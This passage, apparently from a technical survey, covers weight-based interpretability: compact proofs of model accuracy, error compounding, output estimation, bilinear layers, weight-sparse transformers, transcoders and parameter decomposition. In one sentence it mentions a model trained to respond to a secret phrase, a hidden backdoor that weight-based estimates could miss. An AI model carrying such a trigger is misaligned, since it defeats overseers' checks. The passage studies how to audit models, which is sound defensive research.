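This is good evidence that worst-case hardness need not prevent useful guarantees, but it is far from a guarantee about a language model. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, along with smooth gates, attention and normalization. The aircraft properties are also easy to state as linear conditions on distances, speeds and scores, but nobody knows how to write "the model never deceives its user" in that form. A proof by case-splitting can also show that a property holds without testing any explanation of why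 it holds.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of how a model works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions, and no MLP, normalization or biases. The models average 99.92 percent accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

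The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. This preference hardly depends on which number is in the last position, where the models give their answer.

Each proof consists of a computation and a mathematical argument. The computation turns the weights into a number, and the argument shows that for any weights this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in its computation. The table gives five examples, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models:

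| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 percent |
| Treats the paths through the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3 percent |
| Also uses the preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2 percent |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9 percent |
| Also avoids multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6 percent |

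The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, in the input 10, 20, 50, 30, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the model is right when the other two numbers are both 10, when they are both 20, and in a few similar cases, it must also be right when one is 10 and the other is 20. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

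The fourth row shows how a proof can guarantee less accuracy than the model actually has. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number that is either 0 or 1. The parts are 5 and 0 when the number is 0, and 0 and 5 when it is 1. The sum is always 5, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

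To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, they count the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour. This count is 2³⁰ for the proof that runs every input and about 2¹⁴ for the second proof. Across all their strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they did not understand how the matrices carry out copying. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for models that matched the assumed attention pattern more closely. This evidence suggests a link between short proofs and understanding, but it comes from one simple task that all the models solve in much the same way.

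### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify a major obstacle to shorter proofs, which they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a matrix usually leaves out a remainder that looks like noise. A proof cannot rely on these remainders cancelling from one matrix to the next, so it has to allow for the worst combination.

Suppose the first step of a computation leaves an unexplained error of 0.1, with unknown sign, in each of 100 numbers. The second step adds these numbers using unexplained weights of size 0.1, also with unknown signs. A proof must allow for the worst case, in which all the signs match and the total error is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the signs are random, the typical error is only √100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the proof overstates it by a factor of 10. If the second step produces 100 such numbers and a third step of the same kind follows, the worst-case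 limit rises to 10, while the typical error is still 0.1.

The same thing happens in the trained models. In one of them, the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the parts of each matrix that they could explain. They then tried to limit how far two attention scores for the same last number could differ because of the remainder:

| How the difference is limited | Limit |
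|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainder and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply it out, then use only the largest factor by which it stretches a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. The true remainder of 1.85 is therefore usually harmless, but an error of 43 could outweigh a gap of six between two numbers. The limit of 2,732 guarantees nothing, because an error that large would exceed the whole range of scores for the numbers 0 to 63. A more careful method lowers the limit to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, and a faster version gives a limit of 97.

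Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short, readable explanation exists for why such errors stay small. Interference weights could be one source of these errors in a large model. It is hard to tell in advance which leftovers really lack structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remaining entries of the four matrices with random ones, the largest difference averaged 1.31, below the true value of 1.85.

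### Replacing a sum over neurons with an integral

The max-of-four models have no activation functions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. The paper's transformer adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, so the MLP layer supplies the nonlinear part of the computation.

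The model represents each number by waves, cos(ka) and sin(ka), for a few frequencies k. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP doubles the frequency of these waves, but they had established this by running the model on all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how the weights produce the result. They found that most neurons use mainly one frequency. Apart from a scale that all neurons of that frequency share, neuron i contributes roughly

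w_i × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ_i)) × cos(kc + 2φ_i)

to the score of the answer c. The number φ_i, the neuron's phase, shifts the wave that the neuron reads. The shift in its output weights is almost exactly twice as large. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

One can picture each neuron's contribution as the area of a rectangle with width w_i. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

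∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, and it no longer mentions any neuron. For a = b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons, one of them at phase 0, would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

This explanation also gives a limit on the error that holds for every input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these errors requires only the rectangles' widths and the neurons' phases. If the phases are evenly spaced and each is in the middle of its rectangle, the limit is π times the spacing. For sixteen neurons that is 1.23, which is useless because the area is never more than 0.667. The phases Yip and colleagues plot for one frequency are 0.054 apart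 on average, which would give a limit of 0.17 if the spacing were even. It is uneven, so the actual limit is looser.

Yip and colleagues report that their error bounds are smaller than the average size of the integral, and that the time to compute them grows linearly with the number of parameters. Bounds this tight show that the integral describes much of what the layer does. They do not prove that the model's answers are correct, because an error smaller than the integral can still change which answer scores highest. The same pattern appeared in 150 more transformers trained on the task.

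This is a clear example of an explanation that covers many gates at once without listing which are open. It works because the neurons differ in a single number, their phase, and together cover its whole range. It is unknown whether neurons in language models form equally regular families.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Because worst-case errors grow so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. In the example with 100 numbers, this would mean assuming random signs and using 0.1 as the likely error instead of 1, which gives an estimate from the weights rather than a proof.

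Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They assume independent standard normal inputs. For a single unit ReLU(3x1 + 4x2), the pre-activation is then normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a known formula gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

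In deeper layers the activations are no longer normally distributed, so the method tracks their cumulants. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method updates the cumulants directly at each weight matrix and uses an approximate formula at each activation function. Tracking more cumulants takes more compute, but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

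Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, their best versions outperformed random sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in the trade-off between squared error and computation. With four layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight layers, the versions that track the most cumulants did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the target error small enough, but the proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

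The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output unit's value exceeds 3. Sampling is of little use when an event is so rare that it is unlikely to appear in any sample. The new method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require.

This method could help detect behaviour that a test set would miss, but it cannot yet be applied to a trained language model. It requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for text. Its accuracy guarantees also hold only for random weights. If a model had been trained to respond to a secret phrase, an estimate that treats its weights as random could miss that response.

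Wu and colleagues propose separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but have not yet worked out how. They also conjecture that an estimate based on a network's mechanism can always match one based on sampling, provided the method has access to the training history. They think finding the structure in a trained network will probably require this history as well as the final weights.

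## Changing the model or its description so that the weights can be read

A researcher who cannot read a model's weights has two options. The first is to train a different model with more readable weights, but findings about the new model may not be true of the old one. The second is to keep the model and describe it in new units, but the description may not match the model.

### Bilinear layers

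A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU function:

W_down(W_gate x * W_up x)

Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, so each output is a sum of products of two inputs with fixed coefficients. The coefficient of x_j × x_k in output i is

b_ijk = sum over units a of W_down,ia × W_gate,aj × W_up,ak

These coefficients form a third-order tensor, which is a block of numbers with three indices. The tensor describes the layer completely, and calculating it requires no data.

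Suppose a layer has two inputs, two units and one output. The first unit computes x1 × (x1 + 2x2), the second computes x2 × (2x1 + x2), and the output is their sum, x1² + 4x1x2 + x2². For a single output, the tensor is a matrix:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 1 | 2 |
| **x2** | 2 | 1 |

The coefficient 4 appears as two entries of 2, because x1x2 and x2x1 are the same product. The eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it only stretches, are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 3 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −1. The output therefore equals

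3 × ((x1 + x2)/√2)² − ((x1 − x2)/√2)²

| Input | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The layer responds strongly when its inputs agree and negatively when they are opposite. Neither unit's weights show this on their own.

A small increase in x1 changes the output at a rate of 2x1 + 4x2. At (1, 0) the output rises at a rate of 2, and at (0, −1) it falls at a rate of 4. The effect of x1 still varies with the input, but a reader can calculate it for untested inputs because the coefficients 2 and 4 are fixed.

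A full-size layer has too many of these coefficients to read one by one. But for any chosen output direction, the layer reduces to a matrix like the one above, and each eigenvector of that matrix contributes separately to the output. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a reader can ignore the rest with little error.

### Reading a digit classifier from its eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits with one bilinear layer. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were noticeably large. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01 percent. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret but generally seem to detect shapes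 that a 5 lacks.

Models of the same size from different training runs had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. This is some evidence that the eigenvectors reflect the task and not chance differences between training runs. In classifiers trained without added noise, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on certain outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting that the researchers could see without running the model on any image.

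Pearce and colleagues also worked on a puzzle from an interpretability challenge, in which the solver has to discover the rule a classifier follows. The classifier answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. An earlier solution required the dataset and a hint. Because their method does not work on the architecture used in the challenge, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and explained that instead. They found the picture in the model's one large positive eigenvector. The task suits their method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

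Bilinear layers lose little performance. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier work in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers at language modelling and almost as well as SwiGLU layers. In their own comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss with the same training time and a slightly higher loss with the same amount of data.

The main drawback is that someone has to train a new model, which still has most of the other obstacles. Attention and normalization remain, and each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. Superposition also remains. To study a language model, Pearce and colleagues rewrote the tensor in terms of features from sparse autoencoders, and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not". But the autoencoders learned those features from data. With 10,000 input features, each output feature has about 50 million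 coefficients, one for each pair of input features, and many of these could be interference.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, deal with superposition and the number of connections instead. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

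A neuron in such a model can read from and add to only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. It also removes many unwanted virtual weights. For example, if two neurons each use three channels of a 2,000-channel stream, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero unless they share a channel, which happens for fewer than one in 200 random pairs. The individual channels also become meaningful, because rotating the stream would destroy the zeros in the neurons' weights.

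To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the activations outside the circuit replaced by their averages. They measured a circuit's size in edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

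The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If each open bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would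 fail on long lists, and the complete model did. A weight-based check is meant to find failures like this one, which the original task had not revealed.

### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, according to figures that Yan and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

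The models keep GELU and RMSNorm, so a connection's effect can still vary with the input. A reader can track both gates in a circuit with two neurons. The normalization scale is harder to track because it depends on the whole residual stream, including channels outside the circuit.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A small circuit that performs a task may differ from the one the complete model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, which also look interpretable. He then tested whether these circuits were faithful to the complete model.

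In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. It is slightly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but if pruning can build a circuit for a meaningless task, it can also build the wrong circuit for a real one.

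Drori found signs that pruned circuits work differently from the complete model. In the complete model for the pronoun task, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit succeeds only because the values the head carries are close to zero everywhere except at the name. Other nodes changed their meaning. For instance, one node detects questions in a pruned circuit but not in the complete model.

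Another test used sentences with two names, in which the pronoun refers to the first. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by giving the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The complete model can't be relying on this shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on the same-gender sentences, so they were evidently using the shortcut.

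Normalization contributes to the problem because pruning shortens the final residual vector, and the final normalization then magnifies whatever is left. When Drori kept the complete model's normalization scales, the circuits became much larger but did not consistently generalize better.

These results do not directly apply to every circuit in the original study. Drori set deleted activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the complete model severely harms its performance. This shows that the nodes matter to the model, but not that they have the same role there as in the circuit.

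Drori criticizes the pruning method and does not draw conclusions about weight-sparse training itself. A sparse model's weights don't depend on the pruning, and a reader could follow the connections directly. In the string-closing circuit, the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Understanding what these four components do on every input requires accounting for the other 32 as well. That is still far easier than in an ordinary model, where each neuron has hundreds or thousands of connections.

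Gao and colleagues also report preliminary results on using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training penalizes any change in the output when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The sparse model then describes the ordinary one, and its usefulness depends on how well the two match.

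### Transcoders

The most common way to describe an existing model in new units is to train transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the form

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

with far more units than x has entries. Each unit is a feature. Its row of W_enc, the encoder vector, determines when it becomes active, and its column of W_dec, the decoder vector, is what it adds to the stream. Training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP layer, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero.

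The virtual weight from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Only the first feature's activation, which multiplies this weight, depends on the text. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, find features before and after an MLP layer, but the connection between those features runs through thousands of neurons whose gates change with the input, so researchers have to measure its strength again on each text.

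Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why a fixed virtual weight is useful. If an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would also activate it. The fixed connections can help answer this because they include features that were inactive on that text. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix also shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary activates that feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds to Polish and other European surnames.

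The transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of features from a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

Transcoders replace thousands of partly open gates with a few active features, but each feature still has its own ReLU gate. Attention, normalization and interference also remain, and the description now depends on the text used to train the transcoder.

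### How many features the weights can describe

WeightLens reads features from unusually large virtual weights. With it, Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained descriptions that passed their check for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B.

They then used a language model to rate about 250 descriptions per layer. WeightLens's descriptions were generally clearer than those from activation-based methods, and the features generally responded more reliably to examples that fit their descriptions. However, the features were also more likely to respond to examples that didn't fit, probably because WeightLens misses the role of context.

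Many features in the early layers respond to single tokens, so the method works for a larger share of features there. In Gemma and Llama, the share falls in the middle layers, and in one middle layer of Gemma most features respond only to very specific contexts. The share partly recovers in later layers, where some features connect a token to a common continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". Activation-based methods also gave poor descriptions of the features that lacked a valid one, so the failure is not due only to reading weights.

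### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder can produce the right outputs without using the layer's own mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, compares this to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different steps. Someone who reads the transcoder's weights correctly could therefore still be wrong about how the layer computes its outputs.

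Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons in the original layer. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron.

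A SwiGLU neuron reads with two vectors, so the researchers first had to decide what to compare the encoder with. When the gate reading g is well above zero, the neuron's output is close to g times the up reading u, and

g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

As in the bilinear example, the product splits into two squares. If u is positive, the output is largest when g + u is large, so the neuron responds to the sum of its gate and up vectors, while if u is negative, it responds to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its output.

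In late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of all features but 58 to 83 percent of activations. They were much rarer in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of a group of neuron features lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

The other features have a weaker connection to the original layer. When the researchers trained transcoders twice with different random starting values, few features appeared in both runs:

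| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among these |
|---|---|---|
| about 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| about 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| about 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making a transcoder 30 times wider only doubled the number of features that reappear. That number levelled off near 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer.

They also compared the slopes of the two functions, meaning how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. A transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its neuron features alone scored as well as the complete transcoder, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. So even when its outputs match the layer's well, the transcoder can respond quite differently to small changes. This is a serious problem for a weight-based check, because a fixed connection between two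 transcoder features may have no counterpart in the model.

For late layers, one could read the neurons directly, since their weights are the model's own weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction of the layer's output. The model's predictions stayed closer to its original predictions than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was less accurate.

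But transcoders find some things that neurons do not show. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs of words that form a phrase. The best transcoder feature for a pair responded to that pair in 75.6 percent of cases, while single neurons almost never did. Gemma used three neurons for the colour red that also have other meanings, and transcoder features combined a few neurons into a cleaner signal. Neurons are also harder to interpret when weakly active. The results cover per-layer transcoders for base models not further trained for chat, and the researchers are unsure how much of what the other features represent is really in the model.

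### Transcoders that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs, shorten the paths in a description of a model, but they can also misrepresent the steps the model takes. Suppose feature A activates B in one layer, and B activates C in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can let A produce both B and C directly. The outputs are the same, but disabling B removes C from the model and not from the description.

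*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions, where the transcoder rewrites long chains as sums of single steps. In two cross-layer transcoders for language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relies on its contributions to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with the toy model result.

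A transcoder can also become too large to read. A preliminary update in the Transformer Circuits Thread notes that transcoders tend to represent addition as a table of individual cases rather than as the simpler rule behind it. Describing everything a model computes case by case would probably take an astronomical number of features. The update proposes replacing each MLP layer with a set of linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time.

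*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, also by Drori, instead reduces the number of connections by masking most of the virtual weights, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Training therefore discourages interference from the start, whereas TWERA is meant to filter it out afterwards. Drori describes the preliminary results as "moderately encouraging". Storing all the virtual weights takes a lot of memory, so he suggests calculating only the connections to features that an ordinary transcoder predicts will be active. This solves the memory problem, but the sparse description can no longer run without the ordinary transcoder.

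### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps the model's own matrices and writes each one as a sum of simpler matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses rank-one matrices. Each reads a single direction v of the input x and writes to a single direction u, adding (x · v)u to the output. A matrix can have more of these components than it has rows or columns, so the components can represent features in superposition. A remainder term keeps the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

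Infinitely many sums have this property, so Braun and colleagues look for one in which the model needs only a few components for each input. They train a second network to predict each component's importance for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all or part of a component with an importance of 0 should not change the model's output.

Training removes unimportant components in many combinations, some chosen at random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible, because removing them all at once can miss components whose effects cancel. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both are part of the computation. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects that this kind of cancellation explains the unfaithful circuits.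 A search that deletes many nodes from a large network can find a set whose effects cancel in the way the task requires.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 components available, the decomposition used about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. The next table shows the model's loss with the remainder left out:

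| Components kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Important ones in full, others scaled down at random | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 percent of its training computation, so the small set of components omits much of what the model learned later.

The decomposition is much weaker against deliberate attacks. The researchers searched for the most damaging way to scale the supposedly unimportant components and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but a reader who ignores these components can't assume that their combined effect is small under every possible change.

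The components gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders performed worse on an objective they had not been trained on. The components were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Allowing more components did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders split broad features into narrower ones. The method also works on attention layers, where most query and key components spanned several heads.

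This description stays closer to the original model than a transcoder does, because its components add up to the model's own weights. It leaves GELU, RMSNorm and the attention softmax in place. It also depends on data, since the importance of each component comes from a network trained on text, and the model has to be run to find which 205 components matter for a token. Braun and colleagues needed one statistic from the data even to summarize the fixed interactions between queries and keys.

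### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan and colleagues measured how units interact through GELU by first replacing one weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, can do this for any weight matrix in a transformer's attention and MLP layers. If a unit between the two matrices reads from 10 inputs and writes to 10 outputs, its 20 numbers replace 100 entries of the original matrix. The intermediate unit for French words reduces the number of weights in the same way.

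Their standard method chooses the two matrices so that they reproduce the original matrix's outputs on sample text. For the output matrix of one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, this took a few thousand tokens, but a transcoder needed about a million to match the original model as well. The resulting circuits for four tasks also had fewer connections. Results were similar for single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B.

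The control was an exact factorization of the same matrix with few zeros. Its circuits needed more connections, so the zeros themselves reduce the number of connections needed.

Errors accumulate when a sparse product replaces every matrix. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their sparse-product method used 20.6 million tokens, while training the weight-sparse model used 2.9 billion. But the extra training changes the values in the matrices, so the result is no longer just a description of GPT-2 but a new model that resembles it. Removing LayerNorm raised the same difficulty.

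A variant without sample text comes closest to a weight-based check, because it is fitted only to the matrix itself. When Yan and colleagues allowed it a quarter as many nonzero values in total as the original matrix, the remaining error was 37 percent of the matrix's overall size. The version that used text had a larger error, 42 percent, but gave better predictions because it was more accurate on the inputs the model usually receives. Both errors are large for a claim about every input, since a proof would have to allow for the worst effect the error could have.

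Another difficulty is that the best-fitting sparse matrices depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer changes these matrices but not the model's behaviour, so two equivalent copies of GPT-2 could have different sparse units. This problem is smaller in a weight-sparse transformer, because training gives the individual channels a role.

The activation function and normalization also stay in place, so the effects of these units still interact.

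### Interference between the new units

New units do not guarantee that the connections between them are meaningful. Turner and colleagues expect virtual weights between parameter components to include interference too. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, for example, each of the roughly 10,000 components in use either reads a direction from the residual stream or writes one to it, and the stream has only 768 dimensions. Many unrelated components must therefore have nonzero virtual weights between them. Braun and colleagues also note that there are more interactions between components than the output depends on.

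Their method deals with this one token at a time, by identifying which components matter for the output. Someone would still have to separate the useful virtual weights from the rest to get a description that covers all inputs. Effectiveness and helpfulness could in principle do this for parameter components too, but they would also require text and computation there.
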